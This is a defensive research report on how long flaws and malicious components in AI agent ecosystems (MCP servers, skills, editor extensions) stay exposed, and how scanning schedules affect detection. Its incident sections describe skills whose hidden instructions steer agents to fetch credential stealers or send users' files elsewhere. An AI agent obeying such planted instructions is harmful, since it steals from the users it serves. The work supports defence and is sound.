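The evidence that AI caused the change is weaker. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter name an AI system as the finder. Most records name no tool, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount. Six organisations that issue CVE records account for two thirds of the increase, so changes in how they report could explain part of it. The age of the flaw is available for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of the rest.

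A more direct test would be how often separate people find the same flaw, since this should happen more often as discovery speeds up. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. They also describe an October 2026 case in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language, within six weeks. This case is consistent with faster discovery, but a single case can't establish a rate.

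Discovery has probably become faster for widely used software, though the records cannot show by how much. Whether the same is true of agent components is unknown. So far, the gains seem to have gone mainly to code owners. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from outside issuers rose 1.6-fold. A small skill or MCP server would benefit only if its maintainer or someone else searched it for flaws.

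### Repairing MCP servers

Repair times for agent components come from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. It covers 53 flaws in 45 servers, of which 35 came from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and 18 from public bug reports on 100 popular servers. Maintainers responded in four ways:

- They repaired 33 flaws as a high priority.
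- They repaired 8 as a low priority.
- They replied to 9 reports without repairing the flaw.
- They did not respond to 3 reports.

In nine of the 12 open cases, the maintainer had already answered the report, so a reminder might achieve little.

The first two groups add up to 41 repairs, the same number that the study examined in detail. These took 37.3 days on average, and the other 12 cases have averaged 92.3 days so far. Dividing the total days for all 53 cases by the 41 repairs gives about 64 days per repair, with a range of roughly 47 to 87 days from chance alone.

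A larger uncertainty comes from assuming a constant repair rate. If instead the 41 maintainers who made repairs did so at a steady rate, averaging 37.3 days, and the other 12 never will, the same data give a different forecast.

| Days after the report | Still open if the repair rate is constant | Still open if 12 of the 53 are never repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% | 57% |
| 90 | 25% | 30% |
| 180 | 6% | 23% |
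| 365 | 0.3% | 23% |

The two versions are hard to tell apart over the first three months in a sample this small. After a year, practically every flaw is gone under one version, while nearly a quarter remain under the other. The true share is probably somewhere in between, since some of the nine maintainers who replied may still act. An organisation that relies on an average repair time of 64 days would badly underestimate how long flaws last in servers whose maintainers have decided not to repair them.

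Some repairs also failed, leaving 4 of the 41 flaws exploitable. Counting only the 37 repairs that worked raises the figure from 64 to at least 71 days, even without the extra days for which the other 4 flaws stayed open. One weak repair was to Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into formatted text. Attackers could use it to reach pages on private networks, so the maintainer added a check on web addresses, but a user then pointed out that attackers could get around the check. Repairs were seldom small, changing an average of 204 lines of code in three files.

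The study probably understates the usual wait. It measures from the first public report, so it leaves out any earlier private exchange with the maintainer. Popular servers and flaws with a CVE record are also more likely than most to have an active maintainer, and many servers may have none. When Kraishan tried to fetch the source code of 17,190 servers from GitHub, the repositories of 2,548 no longer existed at the listed address, so someone who found a flaw in one of them would have no obvious place to report it.

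### From repair to release

The MCP study measures the time until the maintainer changes the source code, but most users can install the change only after a new release. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, measured this gap for Maven, the main system for distributing Java packages. Of the 593 flaws with complete dates, 487 had a fixed release available before they appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For another 66, the maintainer had repaired the code by then but had not released it. For the remaining 40, the maintainer had not yet repaired the code.

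When the release with the fix came after the flaw was published in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the median wait was usually about two weeks to two months, depending on severity and the order of events, though it was longer in a few groups. More severe flaws did not get faster releases. In the group where the repair existed but had no public explanation, the median wait was 57 days for high-severity flaws and 12 days for low-severity ones.

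Repair times for commercial software have hardly changed. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. Among the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians aren't comparable with the 37.3 days for MCP servers, which is a mean and measures time to a code change rather than a release. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so they can't show how vendors treat flaws found by AI.

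Chrome's records give some indication. The browser's developers fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and those that named an AI system as finder in 16 to 26 days. Elsewhere, large batches of AI-generated reports have mostly gone unrepaired, as figures collected by Lbath and colleagues show:

| Source of the reports | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google), selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
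| FuzzingBrain, selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, batch reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, batch | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, batch sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The shares are low partly because some reports were sent too soon before the count to be fixed. The programmes also chose different targets and found flaws of differing severity. Shares were low before the new AI tools, too. From 2019 to 2023, Linux kernel maintainers fixed only 26% of reports within 90 days when the reports came from syzbot, an older automatic testing system. If AI tools multiply the reports and maintainers can handle only a fixed number, flaws will be found sooner but some will wait longer for repair. The total window may then shrink much less than the time to discovery.

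### Installing the repair in ordinary software

Hasan and colleagues also studied when dependent projects installed the fixed releases. They began with 832 flaws in Maven packages and 29,952 projects that depended on vulnerable versions, which gave 44,450 pairs of one flaw and one exposed project. They could date the update in only 1,677 pairs. In 85.3% of these, the project installed the fixed release after the flaw appeared in NVD, with a median delay of 88 days.

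Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the update. For 978 of the updates, the researchers found a public proposal or discussion on GitHub. In the most common sequence (445 updates), the proposal came a median of 105 days after the vulnerability appeared in NVD, and the project accepted it the same day. In the next most common (242 updates), the proposal came after 57.5 days and acceptance took another 6 days. The researchers read 171 of the proposals, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Most projects were evidently doing routine maintenance and received the security repair as part of it.

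This helps explain why automation made such a difference. GitHub's Dependabot tool can propose security updates, which require a published advisory, and version updates, which cover new releases whether or not they fix a flaw.

| Automation in place at the time | Updates | Median days from release to installation | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of Dependabot | 993 | 110.6 | 53% |
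| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 | 47% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 | 31% |

Dependabot may not be responsible for the whole difference, because projects that turn on its version updates may be better run in other ways. Long delays still occurred with it, since someone had to accept each update it proposed. Of the 742 projects in the data, 78% used Dependabot at some point, but its version-update feature was active for only 8.5% of the updates.

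The delays also have a long tail that the medians don't show. For 1,012 updates, the maintainer had released the fix without mentioning the flaw and before NVD published it. Those projects took an average of 329 days to update after the release, while the median across all 1,677 updates was 86 days. The average is the relevant figure for estimating install-days.

Even that average covers only the projects that eventually updated. The other 42,773 pairs, or 96%, have no usable update date, and those projects may have updated without leaving a record or never updated at all. After a project updates, people who run its software may still be exposed because they have an older copy.

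### Outdated agent components

No study has yet measured how long users of agent components take to install security fixes. One obstacle is the lack of a standard way to see what an agent has installed. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that the file listing an application's MCP servers has no standard name, and the most common name appears in only 31% of the projects that have such a file. It also notes that MCP servers have no dedicated vulnerability database, so a tool that found the list would have little to check it against. However, several measurements show how easily components become outdated.

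For skills, the main problem is that copies often miss changes to the original. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) examined 16,244 software engineering skills in people's own repositories over one year, of which 2,462 matched a skill in a central collection. The owners never edited 1,295 of these copies, and about 520 of those (40.2%) missed a later change to the original. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the original changed, and 429 of those copies developed separately instead of taking in the new version. In total, roughly 950 of the 1,210 copies whose originals changed (79%) missed the change. The study counted changes of every kind, so it does not show how many copies missed a security repair, but a repair would have had to reach them the same way.

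How long a flaw lasts in a local MCP server depends largely on whether the user has pinned the version. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that 24.5% of 1,063 coding-agent setups with MCP configuration named at least one package without a version. Such a setup can receive a repair at the next installation or update without anyone editing the configuration. The other 75.5% are not necessarily pinned, since they may use hosted servers or code from the user's own project. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of 9,200 server declarations, lists how often versions are pinned as one of the questions researchers could use it to answer.

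When a server is hosted, its operator, not its users, has to install new versions of the underlying software. Wang and colleagues tested how quickly operators adopted a 28 July 2026 revision of MCP that changed how a client opens a connection. They sent harmless requests in the old and new formats to the 1,000 servers they studied on 24 October and again on 24 November. Among the servers whose responses showed which format they supported, 79.7% supported only the old one in October and 72.9% in November.

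Part of that fall came from servers that disappeared or stopped answering. Of the 422 old-format servers that responded usefully both times, 27 (6.4%) had added the new format. At that monthly rate, half would have added it after about ten months. But 16 of the 27 belonged to one domain, whose operator may have upgraded them together. Without that domain, the monthly rate is 2.7%, and it would take about 25 months for half to add the new format.

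Operators would presumably install an urgent security repair sooner, because the new format is optional and MCP has set no date for retiring the old one. The measurement also covers only what a server shows to a visitor without an account, so a server could have new software and still answer in the old format. Still, the measurement shows that a hosted service can lag well behind the current version, and its users may have no way of noticing.

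Many hosted servers disappear within days. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which searched the internet for MCP servers in July 2026, found that 41.6% of those it had confirmed were gone within three days, between one scan and the next. A disappearance ends the exposure, at least at that address, without any repair, so studies of hosted servers need to record it separately. Counting it as a repair would overstate how responsive operators are, and counting the server as still open would add days of exposure that never happened. If a server returned at a new address with the same flaw, another period of exposure would begin, and a scan that tracks servers by address would record it as a new case.

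## How long malicious components stay available

Public records of malicious components mostly show when a registry began and stopped offering them, so most of the evidence concerns availability, the period in which people could install the malicious version. An exposure window can begin at any point in that period and often outlasts it. In the cases with usable dates, availability ranges from 18 minutes to more than three and a half years.

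### A sweep of two skill registries

The best figures for skills come from Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious ones. They collected their data in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which mainly list skills gathered from public GitHub repositories and don't vet them.

The researchers first searched every skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored passwords or downloading and running another program. Fixed search terms work poorly on ordinary prose, so they also used a language model, GPT-5.2, to check the instructions for attempts to override the user or hide something. They then ran each candidate several times in isolation, using requests the model had written to imitate normal and hostile use. A skill that behaved suspiciously counted as malicious only if two reviewers independently judged it at least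 probably malicious. Most of the 605 candidates the reviewers rejected were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs.

| | skills.rest | SkillsMP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills collected | 25,187 | 73,193 | 98,380 |
| Suspicious candidates | 814 | 3,473 | 4,287 |
| Confirmed malicious | 21 | 136 | 157 |
| Share confirmed | 0.08% | 0.19% | 0.16% |

A single actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%), using one template to impersonate brands in 15 industries, so the 157 are far from independent cases. If all 85 were on SkillsMP, as the actor's label in the dataset suggests, that registry's rate of malicious skills without them was about 0.07%, slightly below the rate for skills.rest. The 85 shared 26 identical lines, so a registry that recognised one could have found the rest with a text search.

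The malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found could have been listed for at most about three months, because the registries were only about that old when the researchers collected their data. They write that the skills went undetected for three months, but they give no dates for individual skills, and most had probably been listed for less time. If attackers had added malicious skills at a steady rate, the average one would have been listed for about six weeks. The researchers' chart shows the numbers accelerating, and if they doubled every month, the average would have been about one month. The skills were still listed when the researchers collected the data, so their full time on the registries also includes the wait for a report and a removal.

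The researchers reported all 157 skills, and the registries removed 147 of them (93.6%) within 30 days. The other ten were still under review when the researchers submitted their paper, but the registries have since removed those too.

The 30-day figure does not show how long a typical removal took, because it treats a skill removed on the day of the report the same as one removed four weeks later. The large actor's 85 nearly identical skills also affect the figure, since a registry can decide on all of them at once. Among the other 72 skills, the share removed within 30 days could be anywhere from 86% to 100%, depending on how many of the ten slower removals were among them.

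The sweep also missed some malicious skills, which presumably stayed listed. Two researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that about 2% were attacks that needed more than one session to unfold, which suggests around 78 missed attacks among all the candidates. They classed another 93% as dormant, meaning the skills had triggers that did not go off during the test. If all of those were malicious, the true total would be in the thousands, but having such a trigger is only weak evidence of malicious intent.

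### Incidents with known dates

Individual incidents are dated more precisely than the sweep, but there are far fewer of them. In May 2026, a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension for managing large code projects, was available for 18 minutes. A tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, for just over 11 hours on 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. It tried to give an attacker lasting remote access to the user's machine. This failed on most machines because the attacker had made mistakes in the code and the extension lacked administrator rights, but it could still send details of the machine to the attacker.

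Rojas (2026) explains in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of the extension directly on the cache from which Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions. The copies had the real extension's identifier. The attacker never broke into Anthropic's systems, and the versions on Microsoft's marketplace were clean, so somebody who monitored only Anthropic's official releases would have seen nothing wrong.

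Heaton (2026), in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*, credits the security firm Phorion with the discovery. Cursor first named only version 2.1.313 as malicious and later added 2.1.312, so users of 2.1.312 could have read the first notice and concluded they had nothing to check.

In an earlier case, an npm package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through a service called Postmark. Its author had no connection with the company, but the first versions worked as described. A version released on 17 September 2025 sent the author a hidden copy of every email. Koi exposed it eight days later, on 25 September.

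The largest campaign by number of skills hit ClawHub, the official registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* counts 28 malicious skills published from 27 to 29 January 2026 and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. Most posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and tricked users into installing programs that stole passwords and digital wallets. SkillSafe's *ClawHavoc* dates the first public disclosure, by Koi, to 1 February. By then, the first batch had been available for three to five days, and the attackers kept uploading for another day.

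ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) dates the discovery of the skills to 27 January to 1 February, almost the same period in which attackers published them. ThaiCERT probably reported publication dates as discovery dates. A database that used both sets of dates without checking them would record a delay of about zero between publication and discovery.

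Estimates of the campaign's size also vary. ThaiCERT counted more than 230 malicious skills, OpenSourceMalware 414 and SkillSafe 1,184. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the early OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The counts differ partly because the campaign was still growing when the first reports came out.

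Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the most detailed timeline. In July 2026, an attacker cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and the copies appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel.

- 5 July: The cloned skills first appear on skills.sh and are still harmless.
- 6 July: The attacker adds malicious code to the surrounding repository but leaves the skills unchanged.
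- 11 July: The attacker alters the skills so that they direct agents to a program that steals passwords and access keys.
- 1 August: Zenity Labs finds them.
- 2 August: Vercel and GitHub remove the listings and repositories, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The skills were malicious for 22 days and went undiscovered for 21 of them. A user who ran the surrounding code could have been exposed from 6 July, so the longest possible exposure was 27 days. This count excludes the first day of listing, when nothing in the repository was malicious.

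The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Amazon's scanning service, Inspector, and researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first less than two hours after it appeared on 13 July. Mańkowski reported the second within an hour of its appearance on 20 July. PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July, so the packages may have stayed available after they were reported.

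Another credential stealer, fabrice, lasted far longer on PyPI. Its name differs by one letter from that of the popular tool fabric, and it stole keys to Amazon's cloud services. It appeared in March 2021, and the security firm Socket exposed it in November 2024.

| Component | Start | End | Time between | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second PyPI package from the Paperclip attacker | 20 July 2026 | Same day (found) | Under 1 hour | Mańkowski |
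| First PyPI package from the Paperclip attacker | 13 July 2026 | Same day (found) | Under 2 hours | Amazon Inspector, Mańkowski |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor | 29 October 2026 | Same day (removed) | 11 hours | Phorion |
| First 28 skills on ClawHub | 27–29 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 (campaign disclosed) | 3–5 days | Koi |
| postmark-mcp | 17 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 (disclosed) | 8 days | Koi |
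| Cloned Paperclip skills | 11 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 (removed) | 22 days | Zenity Labs |
| fabrice | March 2021 | November 2024 (disclosed) | About 3 years 8 months | Socket |

The rows use different kinds of end dates, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between hours and weeks is too large to be explained by these different end dates. In every row, the people or tools that found the component came from outside the registry offering it.

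### Why some last hours and others weeks

The two hijacked extensions stayed available for minutes or hours. Components that were obscure or began as harmless mostly lasted days, weeks or years. Popularity may explain the difference, because a component with more users has more people who might notice something odd.

Suppose that one install-day in every 10,000 leads somebody to discover the problem. A malicious version on 5,000 machines would then last two days on average, and one on 50 machines would last 200 days. Both would average 10,000 install-days before discovery, but the more popular version would run on 100 times as many machines, which is worse if it steals passwords on its first run.

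Popularity does not explain how long components went unnoticed in the July campaign, however. The Paperclip skills were eighth on the skills.sh list of trending skills on the day they became malicious, yet they went unnoticed for three weeks. That was about 250 times as long as the first PyPI package, which was new and little known. The skills and packages came from the same attacker in the same month and led to variants of the same credential-stealing program.

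A more likely explanation is that somebody was checking new PyPI packages as they arrived, and nobody was doing this effectively on skills.sh. Zenity Labs found the skills only because it analysed a large batch while preparing a talk for Black Hat, a security conference. The 22 days therefore depend partly on the conference's date. If the conference had been in October, the skills might have stayed up until then.

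The attacker also hid the attack better in the skills than in the packages. Both packages contained the program that did the stealing, so a scanner could examine it. The skills' main files described only legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in a separate setup guide, which an agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. That command fetched a program from the attacker's server. Better monitoring would probably have shortened the three weeks, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

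The discovery on PyPI could also have exposed the skills. The first package sent stolen data to the same web domain that appeared in the skills' setup guide. A search of skills.sh for that domain on 13 July could have found the skills two days after they became malicious, instead of 21.

Attackers also make skills hard to recognise in other ways. Liu and colleagues found 84% of the harmful elements in their confirmed cases in the written instructions and only 8.5% in scripts or other code, so a code scanner would miss most of them. One skill copied a legitimate one almost exactly, adding three lines to the original 484. Those lines told the agent to run a "backup" script that sent the user's files to somebody else.

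Attackers can also get past a one-time review by publishing a harmless version first, the tactic that Koi warned Microsoft about. The cloned skills would have passed a review on 5 July but became malicious six days later. postmark-mcp also began as a harmless package. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found hundreds of reserved package names, apparently kept for future attacks, but a scan today would find nothing because the packages are empty.

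### Cases that nobody has caught

The list of dated incidents is right-truncated, like the records of accidental flaws, so it over-represents short windows. Suppose attackers plant 100 malicious components at a steady pace over one year, and people find half of them within a day of planting and the other half after three years on average. By the end of the year, people would have found practically all of the first group but only seven or eight of the second. Almost nine in ten of the components on a list of known incidents would have been found within a day, although the true share is half.

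The bias could also create the apparent difference between hijacked and obscure components. A popular extension that was hijacked a year ago and still hasn't been noticed would be missing from the table. Such cases may be rare, because a popular extension has many users and a legitimate publisher who may notice a release it did not make. But the evidence is only two hijacks, both of which ended quickly. Even if every hijack were eventually discovered, two quick endings out of two would be statistically compatible with as many as 78% of hijacks lasting a long time.

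The skill sweep avoids part of this problem because Liu and colleagues found malicious skills that nobody had reported to them. Their count also gives a rough check on how long malicious skills stay listed. When the number listed is steady, it equals the number added each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays. If 157 were listed in January, the number attackers must have uploaded over the previous 90 days depends on how quickly they disappeared.

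| Average time listed | Malicious uploads in 90 days | Compared with the 98,380 skills listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | About 14,100 | 14% |
| 7 days | About 2,000 | 2% |
| 30 days | About 470 | 0.5% |

If malicious skills stayed available for one day on average, the registries would have had to remove about 157 of them every day, which is very unlikely for registries that did no vetting. Bitdefender's 17% figure for early OpenClaw skills shows that attackers can upload malicious skills in large numbers, but it does not suggest that anyone was removing them that quickly. An average of several weeks is much more plausible. Excluding the large actor, who may have uploaded all 85 skills shortly before the sweep, cuts each figure in the table by about half but does not change this conclusion.

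The average can still miss many quick removals, because a sweep on a single day is more likely to find skills that stay for months than skills that disappear overnight. If nine in ten malicious skills lasted one day and the tenth lasted 90, the long-lived ones would make up 91% of those listed at any given time. The sweep is therefore good evidence that some malicious skills last for weeks, but it can't show that most do.

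Skills are also too new for any to have stayed available as long as fabrice did, and none could reach that length until about June 2029. Nobody yet knows whether malicious skills that will last that long are already in place.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 4,669 malicious PyPI packages. It found that over 72% remained on mirror servers, which hold copies of the registry, after they were discovered. Zenity warns that copies of the Paperclip instructions may also survive in other repositories and skill collections. The removal dates in the incident table therefore show when the main source closed, and some users could have installed the same component from a copy later.

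### What the download figures count

The published sizes of these incidents are even harder to compare than how long they lasted. Zenity reported more than 1.7 million installs for the cloned Paperclip skills, far more than for any other case here. That figure is the sum of the counters that skills.sh displayed for each skill in the family, and Zenity says it does not know how many unique victims there were.

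On 11 July the family had six skills on the trending list, and several of their install counters later stood at nearly 300,000 each. Six counters of that size add up to about 1.7 million. The similar counts suggest that people usually installed the skills together, so the total may count each installation about six times. Counting each one once would reduce the total to around 300,000. Excluding repeat and automated installations would reduce it further, and some installations date from before 11 July, when the skills were still harmless.

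Somebody may also have inflated the install counts. One skill showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the repository. Users may have installed the clone that quickly, but an attacker also has a good reason to fake installs, because a high count moves a skill up the trending list. Zenity does not report any evidence of faked installs.

Even fewer people would have run the stealing program, because an agent first had to open the setup guide and follow it. TechRadar's headline refers to "victims" and "1.7 million downloads", but the article explains that the install count is not a count of unique users.

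Koi used download counts to estimate how many organisations postmark-mcp had affected. It assumed that a fifth of the package's weekly downloads, about 1,500, were in active use, which gave roughly 300 organisations. The one-fifth was a guess, and the calculation treats every download as a separate organisation. A single company whose automated systems reinstall the package 40 times a week would count as eight organisations.

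Small download counts are especially unreliable as a measure of how many people used a package. The fabrice package had about 37,000 downloads over 44 months, or around 28 a day. Mirrors and security scanners download packages automatically, so on many days few or no people may have downloaded it. Its long availability does not by itself mean it harmed many people.

Cursor's figure of 5,000 is more useful because it counts users and covers only the affected versions, but it is still an upper limit, which is how Cursor first described it. The company later explained that it covers everyone who requested specific cached versions on 29 October. Rojas quotes Cursor as saying these users "potentially received the malicious build", so some may have received a clean copy.

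Faster discovery would have lowered the upper limit on how many users the extension reached. If users requested it at a steady rate, 5,000 requests in 11 hours is about 7.5 a minute. At that rate, a malicious version available for 18 minutes, as Nx Console's was, would have reached at most about 135 of Cursor's users.

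## Choosing how often to re-check installed components

Installed components are worth scanning again because they can turn harmful after installation, and because the first scan can miss harm that was already there. How much scanning more often shortens the exposure window depends mostly on what happens to the bad components that the first scan misses.

### The average delay with regular scans

Suppose an organisation scans everything it has installed every *T* days, and each scan has the same chance *p* of catching a bad component, whatever the earlier scans found. A component turns bad at a random moment between two scans, so the next scan comes *T*/2 days later on average. It takes 1/*p* scans on average to catch the component. That means 1/*p* − 1 scans fail first, and each failure adds *T* days:

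expected delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

A realistic value for *p* is 0.61, roughly the sensitivity of the best of three scanners used on ClawHub, the skill registry for OpenClaw. The average delay is then about 8 days with weekly scans and 1.1 days with daily scans. Under this formula, frequent scanning can make up for a poor scanner. A scanner that catches a tenth of bad components on each run would find them after 9.5 days on average if it ran daily.

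### When a scanner misses the same file every time

The formula assumes that each scan has an independent chance of detecting a problem, which is seldom true. A scanner that applies fixed rules gives the same result every time it checks an unchanged file. A scanner built on a language model can give different results on each run, but it will usually keep missing a harmful instruction that closely resembles ordinary ones.

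At the opposite extreme, the scanner catches 61% of bad components at the first scan and never catches the rest. Those stay in use until somebody outside the organisation reports them, *W* days after they turned bad:

expected delay = pT/2 + (1 − p)W

If outside reports take 90 days, weekly scanning gives an average of 0.61 × 3.5 + 0.39 × 90 = 37.2 days, and daily scanning gives 35.4 days.

| Scan interval | Average delay if every scan is a fresh chance | Average delay if misses are permanent |
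|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 34.2 days | 44.3 days |
| 7 days | 8.0 days | 37.2 days |
| 1 day | 1.1 days | 35.4 days |
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 35.1 days |

Scanning seven times as often shortens the average time in use by 1.8 days out of 37. The components that scans miss contribute 35.1 days to that average on any schedule. This assumes outsiders take 90 days to find them. If they took 21 days, as they did with the cloned Paperclip skills, the averages would be 10.3 days with the less frequent scans and 8.5 with the more frequent ones, which is the same 1.8-day difference.

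With weekly scans, catching one more percentage point of bad components shortens their average time in use by almost a day. A second check that found one in 18 of the bad components the scanner misses would therefore shorten it by as much as moving from weekly to daily scans.

Scanning more often helps much more when the check rarely misses. If *p* is 0.99, moving from weekly to daily scans cuts the average from 4.4 days to 1.4. Comparing installed versions with a list of known bad ones rarely misses, provided the list and the record of installed components are accurate. Searching for malicious components that nobody has reported yet misses more often, and a different kind of check usually helps there more than a shorter interval.

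### What three scanners catch on ClawHub

The 61% comes from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which audited the three scanners whose results appear with ClawHub's skills. One uses a language model, and another is a static analyser, which examines files without running them. The third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus engines.

In June 2026, all three scanners had a usable result for 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). Of the 61,990, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 were flagged by all three.

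Disagreement alone can't show which scanner is right, so two people with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They then settled their differences by discussion. The 180 came from a pool of 276 skills whose archived files exactly matched the registry's latest version, and Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent that pool.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision (share of its flags that reviewers agreed with) | Specificity (share of acceptable skills it left unflagged) |
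|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person ought to examine, such as a risk to privacy or money, so a flagged skill is not necessarily malicious. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills (39%) met this standard, whereas Liu and colleagues confirmed malice in only 0.16% of the skills on two other registries. The scanners' labels are similarly broad. The language-model scanner labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. Its sensitivity to deliberate malice could therefore be well above or below 61%.

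The pool is also small, and it contains only skills that did not change between an archive made in March and the June snapshot. From sampling error alone, the language-model scanner's sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 70%. Across that range, the average delay in the weekly example falls from 44 days to 29, a far larger difference than any change of schedule would make.

Using all three scanners together catches only slightly more of the skills with real concerns than using the language model alone. Reviewers flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged, or about 37 of 154. The three scanners together therefore caught about 65% of the skills with real concerns, compared with 61% for the language model alone. Reviewers would have had about 25 more skills to examine, only four or five of which had real concerns.

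### Choosing a second check

A second check is useful if it finds what the first one misses without adding too many false alarms. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, using 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Two versions of a tool called SAP apply different learning methods to the same 140 features of a package. Each catches about 66% of the malicious packages, but they miss nearly all the same ones, so running both catches almost no more than running one.

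GuardDog, which uses written rules to search for suspicious patterns, catches 89.9%. The researchers' reconstruction of SocketAI, which uses a language model to judge the code, catches only 44.4%. Together they catch 95.1%, because SocketAI finds about half of what GuardDog misses. The share of flags that are correct drops only slightly, from 97.0% to 96.5%.

Adding a detection tool that raises many false alarms can do more harm than good. Packj's static mode catches 98.7% of malicious packages by flagging almost any package that could do something sensitive. When Guo and colleagues combined it with GuardDog, Packj added 665 correct detections and 6,015 false alarms, leaving half of all the flags wrong.

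Scanning every package with a fast tool and sending only the flagged ones to a slow tool saves computing time and removes false alarms, but it can't catch anything the fast tool missed. Requiring flags from both GuardDog and IntelGuard, a tool that gives a language model examples of known malware for comparison, catches 86.3% of malicious packages, while accepting a flag from either catches 97.4%. Shortening the long waits therefore requires running the slow tool on the components that the fast one passed.

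At the speeds Guo and colleagues measured, GuardDog would scan 200 components in under nine minutes, and SocketAI would take about eight hours. The slower scan may still be practical if it runs once per version.

Rates in everyday use are probably lower. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detectors caught roughly 95% of malicious packages in a test collection but 69% of those arriving on PyPI, with the same limit on false alarms. Both studies also tested code packages, whereas the harmful part of a skill is usually in its written instructions.

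Detection rates can also fall over time. The same version of SAP caught 87% of the malicious packages published in 2021 but only 39% of those published in 2023. In the weekly example, such a drop would lengthen the average delay from about 15 days to 56. Updating the scanner can matter more than running it often, and an update is also the best reason to scan unchanged files again.

### How quickly a snapshot ages

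A scan covers only what existed when it ran. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 internet-facing MCP servers on 21 July 2026, but 193 of them (41.6%) were unreachable in a second scan on 24 July. The second scan also found 25 servers that the first had not. If servers kept disappearing at that rate, half of the original list would be gone in less than four days.

Some of this turnover may come from the measurement itself. The number of addresses to test rose from 3,485 on 18 July to 3,948 on 21 July and 4,110 on 24 July, while the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, then fell to 296. New and abandoned servers alone seem unlikely to explain such large swings within six days. A server that was restarting or running on a closed laptop would have counted as gone. The study also had a single author and covered no local servers.

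The riskiest servers were less likely to disappear than the others. Of the 41 that the study rated critical on 21 July, 9 (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 44% of the rest. A week-old list may therefore contain many dead addresses even though most of the dangerous servers on it are still running.

An organisation's own agents probably depend on more stable servers than these, but a server can also change while its address stays the same. In PromptArmor's data, 37% of live connectors changed within about six weeks. At that rate, an organisation with 50 connectors would see one change about every two days. If it reviewed them once a quarter, most of the connectors it had approved would change before the next review.

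### Checks that respond to an event

A scheduled scan spends much of its time on unchanged files. An organisation can also run a check when an event makes a different result likely.

| Event | What to check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New version | All its files, before any of them run | Harm already present in the installed version; code the component downloads later |
| Changed tool description | The new wording, inputs and access | A hosted server that behaves differently behind the same description |
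| New advisory | Whether anyone has the affected version installed | Anything that nobody has reported |
| Unusual behaviour at run time | What the component did and which data it reached | Harm that resembles normal use |

Checking a new version before it runs reduces the delay to zero for whatever the check catches. With a sensitivity of 61%, this shortens the average delay by only 2.1 days compared with a weekly scan. But when the check catches a component that steals credentials, it prevents the theft, whereas a weekly scan would usually find the component too late. Checking before the first run therefore reduces exposed installs as well as install-days. The check needs to cover every file, because the harmful command in the cloned Paperclip skills was in a setup guide, not the main file.

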